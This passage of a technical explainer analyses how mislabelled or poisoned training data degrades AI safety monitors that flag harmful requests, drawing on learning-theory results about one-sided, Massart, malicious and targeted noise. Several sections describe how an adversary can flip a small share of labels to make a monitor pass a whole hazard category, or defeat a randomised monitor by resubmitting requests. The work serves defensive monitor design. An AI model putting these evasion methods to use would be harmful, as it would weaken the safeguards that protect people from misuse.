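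A learner can exploit the fact that every "unsafe" label is correct. It discards every rule that passes an example labelled unsafe, and from the remaining rules it picks the one that flags the fewest other examples. A rule that misses a share b of all examples survives one random draw with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)b. By the same calculation as for clean labels, the number of examples that is enough to eliminate all rules with at least that share of misses is

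m = ln(|H|/δ) / ((1 − ρ)b).

With a million rules, δ = 5% and π = 2%, a limit of 5% on the false-negative rate means b = 0.1%. At ρ = 60%, about 42,000 examples are enough, compared with 17,000 for clean labels and 97 million in the Angluin–Laird bound for a noise rate of up to 20%. (The figure of 42,000 covers only the misses. Keeping false positives low makes its own demands on the sample.)

In *PAC-Learning in the Presence of One-sided Classification Noise*, Simon analyses a strategy called "Minimum One-sided Disagreement". The number of examples it needs matches, up to a logarithmic factor, a lower bound that holds for every strategy. The strategy often leads to computationally hard search problems, but Simon shows how to carry it out quite efficiently for some simple families, such as axis-aligned rectangles.

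Discarding a rule because of a single label is risky, since one safe example labelled unsafe is enough to eliminate the correct rule. Synthetic data can easily contain such errors, for example harmless refusals labelled unsafe. The method therefore suits only datasets in which somebody has confirmed every "unsafe" label.

If the learner knows ρ, it can tolerate some errors of the other kind. Jabbari Arfaee proposes working out how the noise would change each rule's labels and choosing the rule whose noisy labels best fit the data. At ρ = 60%, the correct rule predicts that 40% of the examples it flags are labelled "unsafe". The rule that flags nothing predicts no "unsafe" labels, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 in the data. In one of the thesis's examples, which has only two inputs with flip rates of 75% and 25%, error minimisation fails but the alternative strategy succeeds.

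Statistical queries can also work when the flip rate ρ exceeds one half. If a share s of the requests with some feature is safe, one-class flipping raises the share labelled safe to s + ρ(1 − s). For a feature that belongs on the toy monitor's list, s is zero, so at ρ = 60% the share labelled safe is 60%. For a harmless word with s = 90%, it is 96%. The gap is narrower than with clean labels, but a learner that knows ρ can still tell the two apart.

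### When safe and unsafe cases overlap

If the same text is sometimes harmful and sometimes not, an input x has only a probability p(x) of being unsafe. An example gets the label "unsafe" if it is unsafe and also escapes flipping, so the probability of that label is

(1 − ρ) × p(x).

*Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relation, with a labelling rate in place of 1 − ρ. A monitor trained to estimate probabilities from flipped labels will learn the product (1 − ρ)p(x) instead of p(x).

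If a miss is as bad as a false positive, the best decision is to flag an input when p(x) is above 1/2, which means flagging when the learned score is above (1 − ρ)/2. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the general threshold for class-conditional noise as (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the flip rates of the positive and negative classes. Uniform noise leaves the threshold at 1/2 because the two rates are equal and cancel out.

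A developer who doesn't know about the flips will probably leave the threshold at 1/2 anyway. The monitor then flags an input only if p(x) is above 1/(2(1 − ρ)):

| ρ | Right threshold on the learned score | p(x) needed if the threshold stays at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.25 | none is high enough |

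Once ρ reaches 50%, the score can no longer exceed 1/2 and the monitor flags nothing, which is the same collapse as before. Below 50%, raising ρ does not change the monitor's decisions if p(x) is always 0 or 1, because a cut-off of 0.83 then gives the same decisions as one of 0.5. If the classes overlap, however, each increase in ρ can make the monitor miss more cases that it should have flagged.

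It loses the ambiguous cases first. Coudray and colleagues cite a condition under which the unadjusted threshold still gives the right decisions: the labelling rate must be at least 1/(2p(x)) wherever p(x) is at least 1/2. The condition allows a flip rate of up to 44% for an input with p(x) = 0.9, but only 17% for one with p(x) = 0.6. They also point out that positive cases that are hard to classify tend to have low labelling rates, whereas the condition requires high ones. For example, annotators of cybersecurity requests may well label the dual-use ones as safe when in doubt.

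A developer who considers misses worse than false positives will use a lower threshold, which makes the monitor less sensitive to flips. A threshold of t on the learned score is equivalent to a threshold of t/(1 − ρ) on p(x). With t = 0.1, the equivalent threshold is 0.14 at ρ = 30% and 0.25 at ρ = 60%, and the monitor stops flagging altogether only at ρ = 90%. A safety margin like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers could therefore offset some random mislabelling, although the company introduced it for other reasons.

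Random flips preserve the order of the inputs, because (1 − ρ)p(x) rises whenever p(x) does. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, make the same point using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of unsafe cases caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The best rules for the clean and contaminated data trace the same curve and differ only in their thresholds.

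This holds only if all unsafe inputs have the same flip rate. Suppose one kind of request has p(x) = 0.9 and a flip rate of 60%, and another has p(x) = 0.5 and a flip rate of 10%. Their learned scores are 0.36 and 0.45. Any threshold that flags the more dangerous kind also flags the less dangerous one, so moving the threshold cannot repair the damage.

### Comparisons that survive the flips

Developers often have to compare monitors on a test set with the same labelling errors as the training set. The worse monitor can then have the lower observed error rate, as happened with rules A and B. Menon and colleagues show that random class-conditional flips don't change how two other measures rank monitors, even when the flip rates are unknown.

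Balanced error is the average of the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. One-class flipping moves unsafe examples into the pool labelled safe. Their share of that pool is

β = πρ / (1 − π(1 − ρ)).

The examples that are still labelled unsafe are a random sample of the unsafe class, so the false-negative rate measured on them is right on average. The measured false-positive rate is a mixture. It equals (1 − β) times the true false-positive rate, plus β times the share of unsafe cases that the monitor catches, because catching a hidden unsafe example looks like a false positive. Averaging the two measured rates gives

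observed balanced error = (1 − β) × true balanced error + β/2.

Since β is below 1, a monitor with a lower true balanced error also has a lower observed balanced error. For example, flipping 60% of the unsafe labels in a test set of 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe examples leaves 8,000 examples labelled safe. Of these, 3,000 are unsafe, so β is 37.5%.

| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| True false-negative rate | 10% | 60% |
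| True false-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| True error rate | 7.5% | 30.5% |
| Error rate on flipped labels | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| Balanced error on flipped labels | 23.4% | 37.8% |

On the flipped labels, D has a lower error rate than C, although it misses six times as many unsafe cases. C still has the lower balanced error.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) behaves the same way. It is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. After flipping, a share β of these comparisons is between two unsafe examples, and each has an even chance of scoring higher. The observed AUC is therefore (1 − β) times the true AUC, plus β/2. With the same β, true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 become observed AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75.

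Developers can also use balanced error in training. A monitor minimises it by flagging an input when the input's learned score is above the share of training examples labelled unsafe. That share is 20% in a training set with the same make-up as this test set. A score of 20% corresponds to p(x) = 0.5 (since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), the same cut-off that clean labels would have given. Equivalently, the developer can give each "unsafe" label four times the weight of a "safe" one. Reweighting by the labels as they stand after the flips prevents the collapse at ρ = 50%, but making the set half unsafe before the flips does not.

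Even with this protection, the flips shrink the gaps between monitors by a factor of 1 − β. They also increase Menon and colleagues' bound on how far a trained classifier falls short of the best one by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 1.6 in this example. Both effects are tiny when unsafe examples are rare. In the set with 60 flips among 10,000 labels, β is only 0.6%.

A bigger problem is that balanced error may not be what a monitor's developer cares about. It gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a point of false negatives. A monitor with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a lower balanced error than one with rates of 20% and 0.1%, but it flags 50 times as many safe cases. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Menon and colleagues present strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only measure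 of its kind with this immunity to arbitrary contamination, so a developer with a strict limit on false positives can't simply switch to another immune measure.

### Positive and unlabelled data

A separate literature calls the same problem positive-unlabelled learning. The learner has some confirmed positive cases and a pool of cases whose class is unknown. Coudray and colleagues mention fatigue tests on car parts. If a part cracks, engineers know it is critical, but if it doesn't, a longer test might still have cracked it.

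Treating the whole pool as negative produces one-class flipping. Menon and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In the "censoring" version, the cases come from one population and some positives then lose their label. This is class-conditional noise in which negatives are never flipped. In the other version, the pool is a separate sample of the whole population. A monitor's training data would fit the censoring version if a company labelled its confirmed incidents unsafe and all its other logged traffic safe.

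The theorems on random flips apply if every positive case has the same chance of keeping its label. Coudray and colleagues contrast this with settings where the chance depends on the case. For example, a carrier with symptoms is more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis than one without. Logged incidents probably have the same bias, since crude misuse is easier to notice than subtle misuse.

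If ρ is known and constant, the learner can correct the error count. Each example labelled unsafe represents 1/(1 − ρ) unsafe examples, of which ρ/(1 − ρ) are mislabelled as safe. The corrected count adds 1/(1 − ρ) errors when a rule passes an example labelled unsafe. When the rule flags one, the count subtracts ρ/(1 − ρ) errors, to offset the mislabelled examples that the rule appears to flag wrongly. At ρ = 60% these amounts are 2.5 and 1.5. In the set with 200 unsafe examples, 80 of them still labelled unsafe, the rule that flags nothing now has 80 × 2.5 = 200 errors and the correct rule has 120 − 80 × 1.5 = 0, which are the true numbers.

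The learner then needs to know ρ. With enough data, it can estimate (1 − ρ)p(x), the probability of an unsafe label, for each kind of input. If some kind is certain to be unsafe, its p(x) is 1, and the highest of these probabilities equals 1 − ρ. A maximum of 0.7 would then mean that ρ is 30%. Without such inputs, the data cannot determine ρ, because a maximum of 0.7 could also come from a highest p(x) of 0.875 and a ρ of 20%, or from a highest p(x) of 0.7 and no flips.

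Blanchard and colleagues generalise this into a condition they call mutual irreducibility, which requires that the distribution of safe inputs not be a mixture of the distribution of unsafe inputs and something else, or vice versa. If this holds and the contaminated shares of the pool labelled safe and the pool labelled unsafe add up to less than one, the contaminated data determine both shares. If mutual irreducibility fails, the solution that satisfies their conditions is the one with the most contamination the data allow. For random one-class flipping, 1 minus the highest observed probability is therefore an upper limit on ρ. Their method gave accurate estimates in experiments, including some with signals from radiation detectors, for which pure samples of either particle type are very difficult to obtain.

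Whether a monitor's data meet the condition depends on the domain. An explicit request for a nerve agent recipe may be unsafe whoever sends it, but for dual-use requests such as penetration testing, there may be no input with p(x) = 1. The estimate also requires a constant flip rate. If a labelling tool marks every example on one topic as safe, the observed probability there is zero, as it is for a harmless topic. The maximum observed probability comes from other topics, so it does not reveal these errors.

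### Setting the threshold on a contaminated pool

Mislabelled examples can also do damage after training. To limit false positives, a developer typically takes a calibration pool of safe examples and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of them. Suppose that 2% of this pool is in fact unsafe, and that these hidden examples are a random sample of all unsafe cases. By the mixture formula above, which Blanchard and colleagues also use,

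1% = 0.98 × (true false-positive rate) + 0.02 × (share of unsafe cases caught).

The pool of 10,000 contains 200 hidden unsafe examples, and the threshold allows 100 flags. The share caught therefore can't exceed one half, and it reaches one half only if the monitor has no false positives. Even a monitor that scores every unsafe case above every safe one would use all 100 flags on hidden unsafe examples and pass the other 100. With a clean pool, the same monitor could have caught every unsafe case. This can happen even if all the training labels were correct.

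More generally, the share caught is at most the target divided by β. Strict targets are therefore the most vulnerable:

| Hidden unsafe share of the pool, β | Most that a monitor can catch, 1% target | Most that a monitor can catch, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no limit | no limit |
| 0.2% | no limit | 50% |
| 0.6% | no limit | 17% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |

Cunningham and colleagues aimed to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. If one conversation in 500 in a collection like this were harmful, and these were typical of the harmful conversations the monitor is meant to stop, a monitor that flagged 0.1% could catch at most half of them.

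Where the table shows no limit, contamination still makes the threshold too strict. With β = 0.6% and a target false-positive rate of 1%, if a monitor catches 90% of unsafe cases, more than half of the examples it flags in the safe-labelled pool are actually unsafe. Its true false-positive rate is about 0.46%, so the developer could have lowered the threshold and caught more unsafe cases. Blanchard and colleagues note that a target set on a contaminated pool matches the true rate only if the classifier is no better than guessing.

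If the flips are random, the developer can at least see that something is wrong. The examples still labelled unsafe are representative, so testing the monitor on them will show that it misses half of all unsafe cases, but not whether the cause is a weak monitor or a contaminated pool. The developer can find out by reading the flagged examples in the pool. In the example with 2% contamination, if the monitor catches 45% of unsafe cases, 90 of its 100 flags are on unsafe examples, whereas a random sample of 100 from the pool would contain about two. The developer can then correct those 90 labels and set the threshold again.

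## Theorems on labels flipped by an adversary

The theorems on random errors assume that the labels that can be wrong are picked at random, but in what Diochnos calls a poisoning attack, an adversary can make a fixed number of changes and chooses where to make them.

Random flips are a reasonable model of careless annotators. Poisoning models someone who can edit the dataset and wants the monitor to miss something in particular. It is also the safer model for a labelling tool whose errors all fall on one kind of example, as an adversary's would.

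### Flip rates that vary but stay below one half

Massart noise lies between these two cases. Each input x has its own flip rate η(x), and no rate exceeds a limit below one half. An adversary can choose the rates that do the most harm, but each flip is still random, and a perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) points out that this model is equivalent to the one in Sloan's theorem, where an adversary controls each label with a fixed probability.

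Some of this protection remains when no rule is perfect. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) consider flip rates that can vary by input but don't depend on whether the example is really safe or unsafe. They prove that the best classifier for the flipped labels is then also the best for the clean labels, provided that the learner has a rich enough family of classifiers to choose from. If, in addition, no flip rate exceeds 40%, a classifier's excess error on clean data is at most five times its excess error on the flipped data.

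This result applies only if a miss is as bad as a false positive. A threshold of t on p(x) corresponds to a threshold of t + η(x)(1 − 2t) on the learned score, which is the same for all inputs only when t is one half. With t = 0.1, the right threshold on the learned score is 0.14 for an input with a flip rate of 5%, but 0.34 for one with a flip rate of 30%. A developer who wants a safety margin would therefore have to know the flip rate for every kind of input.

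In one-class flipping, the flip rate depends on the true label as well as the input. The general formula of Menon and colleagues replaces the constant ρ in the learned score (1 − ρ)p(x) with a separate rate ρ(x) for each input. Massart's condition fails once most examples in one category of unsafe examples are mislabelled. A monitor with a threshold of one half then passes the whole category, so an adversary who can choose which examples to flip has a strong incentive to concentrate the flips in one category.

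### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

Error minimisation can require too much searching to be practical. With 200 features instead of 20, the toy monitor would have about 10⁶⁰ possible lists. In 1988 Sloan asked whether any efficient algorithm could learn such lists under his noise model. Three decades later, no known efficient algorithm was guaranteed to get its error down to even 49% when no input had a flip rate above 1%.

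Diakonikolas and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for all linear rules, which include these lists. It first fits a linear rule by minimising a convex penalty, a stand-in for the number of errors that is easy to minimise. The fitted rule may be poor overall, but it always does well in some region far enough from its boundary. The algorithm keeps the rule's predictions in that region, fits a new rule to the remaining examples, and repeats, producing a sequence of linear rules instead of a single one. The repetition is necessary because minimising a convex penalty once over the whole dataset can give a rule hardly better than guessing.

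The guarantee is an error of at most η + ε, measured against the labels after flipping, where η is the upper limit on the flip rates. Up to a share η of those labels are wrong, so the error against the true labels is at most 2η + ε. Under one-class flipping, the wrong share is only τ, so the limit is η + τ + ε.

Suppose every unsafe example has a flip rate of 30%. In a balanced training set, the guarantee limits the true error to 45% plus ε, which is barely useful because a monitor that flags nothing has an error of 50%. If only 2% of the examples are unsafe, the limit is 30.6% plus ε, but a monitor that flags nothing has an error of 2%, so the guarantee is useless.

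Probably no fast algorithm does much better. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d/ε², where d is the VC dimension, is enough to come within ε of the best rule's error. But Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) prove in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can push the error far below η, even when the best rule disagrees with only a tiny share of the labels. This can happen when unsafe examples are rare but often flipped, because η is then large while few labels are wrong. Nearly all known learning methods fit the statistical-query model. However, the proof relies on specially constructed distributions, and efficient algorithms with near-optimal error exist for some well-behaved ones.

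### The worst case for error minimisation

The derivation below assumes that an adversary chooses which unsafe labels to flip, that the learner has time to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels, and that the family contains a perfect rule. It counts disagreements directly and does not come from a published theorem.

Let the training set contain U unsafe examples, of which the adversary relabels F = ρU as safe. The perfect rule disagrees with exactly those F labels. Suppose that error minimisation picks a rule that flags A safe examples and passes M unsafe ones, and that the adversary had flipped G of those M. This rule has three kinds of disagreement:

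- It flags A safe examples.
- It passes M − G unsafe examples that kept their label.
- It flags F − G unsafe examples that lost their label.

The total cannot exceed F, or the learner would have picked the perfect rule instead. So A + M − G + F − G ≤ F, which simplifies to

A + M ≤ 2G ≤ 2F.

Dividing by U gives a false-negative rate of at most 2ρ on the training examples. Each flip can cause the learner to miss two unsafe examples, the flipped one and another whose correct label the learner overrides. False positives count toward the same limit, so a rule with the maximum number of misses has no false positives.

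The limit for new requests is higher, because a rule's false-negative rate in the sample differs by chance from its rate in the distribution the sample came from. For a family of a million rules and 50,000 unsafe examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 1.3 percentage points for this difference, with 95% confidence. With 200 unsafe examples, the allowance is about 21 points. It covers every rule in the family at once, so it holds whichever labels the adversary flips.

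The same factor of two appears in the theory of nasty noise. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) introduced an adversary who sees the whole training set and replaces, on average, a share η of the examples with anything. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η, and that for families with finite VC dimension any error above 2η is achievable with enough examples. One-class flipping is a special case with η = τ. If the overall error is 2τ and every error is a miss, the false-negative rate is 2τ/π, which equals 2ρ.

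The same budget therefore does more damage when unsafe examples are rarer:

| Unsafe share of the training set, π | Highest false-negative rate, 0.1% of all labels flipped | Highest false-negative rate, 1% of all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 2% | 10% | no limit |
| 0.1% | no limit | no limit |

These figures do not include the allowance for sampling error. "No limit" means that ρ has reached one half, at which point a rule that flags nothing fits the labels at least as well as the perfect rule.

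### Losing a whole category

The 2ρ bound is tight. A training set might have 100,000 examples, half of them unsafe, with 2,000 of the unsafe ones in one hazard category. An adversary who relabels 1,001 of those 2,000 as safe changes about 1% of all labels and 2% of the unsafe ones.

The correct rule now disagrees with 1,001 labels. A rule that passes the whole category as safe but is right about everything else disagrees only with the category's 999 remaining correct labels. If the family contains this second rule, it fits the labels better than the correct rule does. It misses 2,000 of the 50,000 unsafe examples, a false-negative rate of 4.0%, just under the bound of 4.004%. Overall accuracy on clean labels falls only from 100% to 98%.

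If the adversary had to flip 1,001 unsafe labels at random, only about 40 of them would be in this category. The correct rule would then disagree with about 1,920 fewer labels than the rule that passes the category.

Diochnos gives a similar example with rules that depend only on how many features an input has. Inputs with the same number of features form a group, and error minimisation gives each group its most common label. The adversary picks groups that together make up slightly more than a fraction ε of the data and flips just over half the labels in each. Flipping slightly more than ε/2 of all labels is therefore enough to force an error of at least ε, and a larger sample does not prevent this.

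The 4% in the hazard example is an average over the unsafe examples in the training set, and real unsafe requests may be distributed differently. If 30% of real unsafe requests fall into the missed category, the false-negative rate in use is at least 30%. An attacker who flipped the labels would presumably send only requests from that category, and the monitor would pass all of them.

Small categories also take few flips to hide. A category with 20 examples takes 11, or 0.011% of the labels, if the family is flexible enough to single that category out. A reviewer who checks 100 random examples labelled safe has an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 1,001 flips. If there are only 11 flips, a reviewer who checks 1,000 such examples has an 80% chance of finding none. The smaller attack adds only 0.04 percentage points to the false-negative rate under the training mix, but it is just as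 effective for a person interested in that one topic. Collecting more examples of each serious hazard raises the number of flips an adversary needs, even if those hazards are rare in real traffic.

### Datasets that no learner can tell apart

To show that no other way of learning would avoid these losses, theorists construct two situations that call for different rules but produce the same data. Kearns and Li used this method in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* for malicious noise, in which the adversary can replace both the input and the label of randomly chosen examples. Diochnos gives a simplified version of their proof that needs only two kinds of input.

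Suppose that 99% of requests are of an ordinary kind u, whose correct label is known, and 1% are of a rare kind v. Consider two situations, one in which v is unsafe and one in which it is safe. The adversary replaces every example it can with a request of kind v that has the wrong label. Suppose it replaces 100 of 10,100 examples, and the 10,000 honest ones consist of 9,900 of kind u and 100 of kind v, all correctly labelled. In both situations the learner sees the same 9,900 examples of u, 100 of v labelled safe and 100 of v labelled unsafe.

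The learner has no basis for choosing between the two situations. Whichever label it gives v, it will have an error of 1% in one of them, and more data of the same kind will not help. The adversary controlled 100 of the 10,100 examples, or 0.99%. In general, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the rate of malicious noise is

ε / (1 + ε)

or higher. If an adversary has a higher rate, it can leave some examples alone to bring the rate down to this value.

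This limit is severe for a monitor. As before, a false-negative rate below 5% at π = 2% requires ε = 0.1%, so an adversary must control fewer than about 10 examples in 10,000. Kearns and Li's version is closer to what a developer would want, because it limits the false-negative and false-positive rates separately. The learner draws safe and unsafe examples from separate sources, each with the same rate of malicious noise. To keep both error rates below 5%, that noise rate must be under 4.8%. They also show that a rule with close to the fewest disagreements with the training labels is good enough if the noise rate is below ε/4.

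Kearns and Li also prove that learners that use examples of only one class tolerate much less noise. The toy monitor's simple procedure is such a learner, because it uses only examples labelled safe. For conjunctions of n features, the limit is ε/(n − 1), and the same argument applies to the toy monitor's lists. With 20 features and ε = 1%, the limit is about 0.05%.

The proof for malicious noise depends on the adversary's power to alter inputs. The adversary turns ordinary requests into extra copies of v, which is impossible by changing labels alone. If the examples were picked at random and the adversary could only flip their labels, it could mislabel about 1% of the v examples, and the correct label would still have a large majority.

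An adversary that chooses which labels to flip can create the same confusion without changing any inputs. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, summarises the argument behind the 2η limit. If a single input makes up a share 2η of the data and the adversary flips half of that input's labels, the labels are evenly split whether the input is really safe or unsafe.

But this argument needs the adversary to relabel unsafe examples as safe in one situation and safe examples as unsafe in the other. If the learner knows that only unsafe examples can have wrong labels, a single remaining "unsafe" label proves that the input is unsafe, and the hazard example has 999 of them.

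The strategy that Simon analysed for random one-sided noise uses this by discarding every rule that passes an example labelled unsafe. The rule it picks can miss only training examples that the adversary flipped, so its false-negative rate on the training set is at most ρ, half the limit for error minimisation. Against this strategy, an adversary with 1,001 flips could hide a category of at most 1,001 examples, so it could no longer hide one of 2,000.

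No fixed rule that uses only the labels can guarantee an error below ρ. If the adversary relabels every unsafe example in a category as safe, the data look exactly as they would if the category were safe and no labels had been changed. A developer might still notice the relabelling from other evidence, such as a record of how many unsafe examples it generated.

### Choosing examples and rewriting them

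A nasty adversary can choose which examples to rewrite, whereas a malicious one can rewrite only examples selected at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* shows that this choice adds little for efficient learners that must work on any distribution of inputs. The paper gives a way to convert a learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η into one with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. At η = 1%, the lowest error that a fixed rule can guarantee under malicious noise is 1.01%, and the conversion raises this to 2%, which is again the 2η limit.

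The result is very different for learners designed for one known distribution, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. Under this assumption, for any ratio r there are learning problems that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at the rate η/r. The proof builds these problems from cryptographic components, so they are unlikely to resemble a monitor's task.

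The difference shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for learners whose output does not change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. Error minimisation has this property because each such pair adds exactly one error to every rule's count. With unlimited computing time, it also achieves an error proportional to η under both kinds of noise.

The adversary's choice of examples matters much more when it can change only their labels. If the labels are flipped at random, then by Sloan's theorem a learner can get its error as close to zero as desired at any noise rate below one half, given enough data and a perfect rule in the family. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can force an error of 2% by flipping 1% of the labels, however much data there is.

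### Monitors that answer at random

The 2η limit applies to rules that always give the same answer to the same input. Blanc worked out the lowest errors that learners can guarantee if their rules may answer at random:

| Adversary | Best fixed rule | Best randomised rule | Values at η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious: chance picks the examples, adversary rewrites them | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 1.01% and 0.51% |
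| Nasty: adversary picks examples and rewrites them | 2η | 1.5η | 2% and 1.5% |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |

If the learner knows the distribution of inputs, or has a trustworthy unlabelled sample from it, the 1.5η in the second row also falls to η. The simplest example of how randomness helps is a single input whose labels are evenly split. A fixed rule may be wrong about it every time, but a rule that flags it with probability one half is wrong only half the time, whichever label is correct.

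For label flips, the randomised learner lowers the worst-case false-negative rate from 2ρ to ρ. Unlike Simon's strategy, it does not require every "unsafe" label to be correct. In the hazard example, a monitor that flagged each request in the category with probability one half would miss about 1,000 of the 2,000 examples instead of all of them.

That improvement might not last in use, because a person whose request the monitor flags could send it again, and would have an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. Making the monitor always give the same answer to the same text would not help much if rewording the request gave the person another chance. A developer could instead have the monitor output probabilities, which Blanc notes is equivalent to using a randomised rule. A monitor that gives the category a 50% probability of being unsafe will flag all of it if the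 threshold is below 50%, but it will also flag the whole category if the category is really safe.

### An adversary who knows the request

In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary wants the monitor to misclassify one particular request. It sees the training set and that request, then changes up to a share η of the training examples. The learner trains on the result without knowing the target. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) defines the error as the probability that some set of changes within this limit would make the learner misclassify the target.

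An error of 50% in this sense means that for half of all requests, an adversary who prepared for that particular request could make the monitor answer wrongly. Different requests may need different changes to the training data, so a single monitor need not get half of all requests wrong.

If the family contains a perfect rule, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension. An example shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose that 100,000 training examples cover 500 topics with 200 examples each, that half the topics are unsafe, and that the family can label every topic independently, so its VC dimension is 500. Each topic has only 1/500 of the examples, so relabelling 101 examples, about 0.1% of the set, can flip just over half of one unsafe topic and make error minimisation label that topic safe. An adversary who must choose the topic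 in advance makes the monitor miss 0.4% of unsafe requests. An adversary who first learns which request matters can use the same 101 flips on its topic, so every unsafe request is vulnerable.

An adversary with a small budget does more harm when no rule is perfect. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest excess error (error beyond that of the best rule) a learner can guarantee is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their argument starts with a single input whose correct label is uncertain, such as a dual-use request that is harmful about half the time.

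Suppose the adversary can change 1% of the labels. A good learner's probability of flagging the request should rise from nearly 0 when 40% of the request's labels are "unsafe" to nearly 1 when 60% are. That range contains ten steps of two percentage points, so at least one step must change the probability by about a tenth. If the true share lies in the middle of that step, the adversary can move the observed share one point up or down, whichever makes the wrong answer more likely. This gives an excess error of around 10%, which is √0.01. With d such inputs, the adversary can concentrate its changes on the one that matters, so dη replaces η under the square root.

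A learner needs randomness to achieve this rate. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to have at least twice the error of the best rule, so if the best rule is wrong just under half the time, the learner is wrong close to 100% of the time. The learner that Chornomaz and colleagues use picks its rule at random, favouring rules that fit the data well, so a small change in the labels only slightly changes each rule's chance of being picked. Chornomaz and colleagues also show how to get the same guarantee when the adversary can see the learner's random numbers.

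The two rates give the following errors for a training set of 100,000 examples. The theorems leave out constant factors, so the figures show only the order of magnitude:

| Family of rules | 10 changes, perfect rule exists | 10 changes, no perfect rule | 1,000 changes, perfect rule exists | 1,000 changes, no perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one score (d = 1) | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
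| Toy monitor with 20 features (d = 20) | 0.2% | 4.5% | 20% | 45% |
| Linear probe on 5,000 activations (d = 5,001) | 50% | 71% | no limit | no limit |

For the linear probe, even ten changed labels leave a guarantee no better than guessing. Bringing dη down to 1% would require limiting the adversary to 0.2 labels in 100,000, which is less than one label. Large neural networks typically have a much higher VC dimension than this probe, so the bounds are useless for them at any realistic budget. The bounds are also weak for the small families when unsafe requests are rare. At π = 2%, a 20% limit on the toy monitor's error does not rule out a monitor that flags nothing.

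The learners that achieve these rates may combine many rules. For a learner that must output a single linear rule in d dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues guarantee only an error of order d³η, which is already about 80% with 20 activations and ten changes in 100,000.

More data helps only if the number of labels the adversary can change does not grow with the dataset. If the adversary can change ten labels regardless of the dataset's size, η falls as the dataset grows, and so do both bounds. If it can change a fixed share of the labels, for example because it controls one of the labelling sources, η and both bounds stay the same.

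Both rates are for the worst distribution of inputs, so a bound too weak to guarantee anything does not mean that a given monitor is easy to attack. If a topic has thousands of consistent examples and the monitor's answers on that topic depend on all of them together, flipping a few labels may change nothing. For each prediction, Hanneke and colleagues' learner can give a number such that an adversary could replace that many training examples without changing the prediction.

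## How far real training methods satisfy the theorems

Many of the guarantees so far apply to error minimisation, but developers usually build a monitor by fine-tuning a language model or training a linear probe. Both methods adjust weights in small steps to reduce a smooth loss, a measure of how badly the monitor's scores fit the labels. Reducing a smooth loss and minimising errors can produce different rules from the same flipped labels.

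### Why developers don't minimise errors directly

A tiny change to a monitor's weights usually leaves every decision the same, so the number of errors doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama also note in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) that finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for linear rules, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a practical amount of time.

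Angluin and Laird proved that the search is hard for an even simpler family, and their proof also applies to the toy monitor's lists of features. It starts from vertex cover, a problem known to be hard. The problem is to find, among n points, some of them joined by lines, the smallest set that includes at least one end of every line. The corresponding training set has one feature for each point. For each point, it contains one request with only that point's feature, labelled safe. For each line, it contains n + 1 copies of a request with the features of both ends, labelled unsafe.

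A list that passes a line request disagrees with n + 1 labels, more than all the single-feature requests together could add. The list with the fewest disagreements therefore flags every line request, so it includes at least one end of every line. Each feature on the list also adds one disagreement, with the request that contains only that feature, so the list is the smallest possible vertex cover. A fast way to find this list would also be a fast way to solve vertex cover.

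If this best list is the true rule, the only errors in the dataset are unsafe requests labelled safe. So knowing that all flips go in one direction doesn't make the search easy.

The proof assumes only that P ≠ NP. Neither it nor the other hardness results above require the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The lower bound of Diakonikolas and Kane needs no assumption of this kind, and the comparison of nasty with malicious noise assumes that one-way functions exist.

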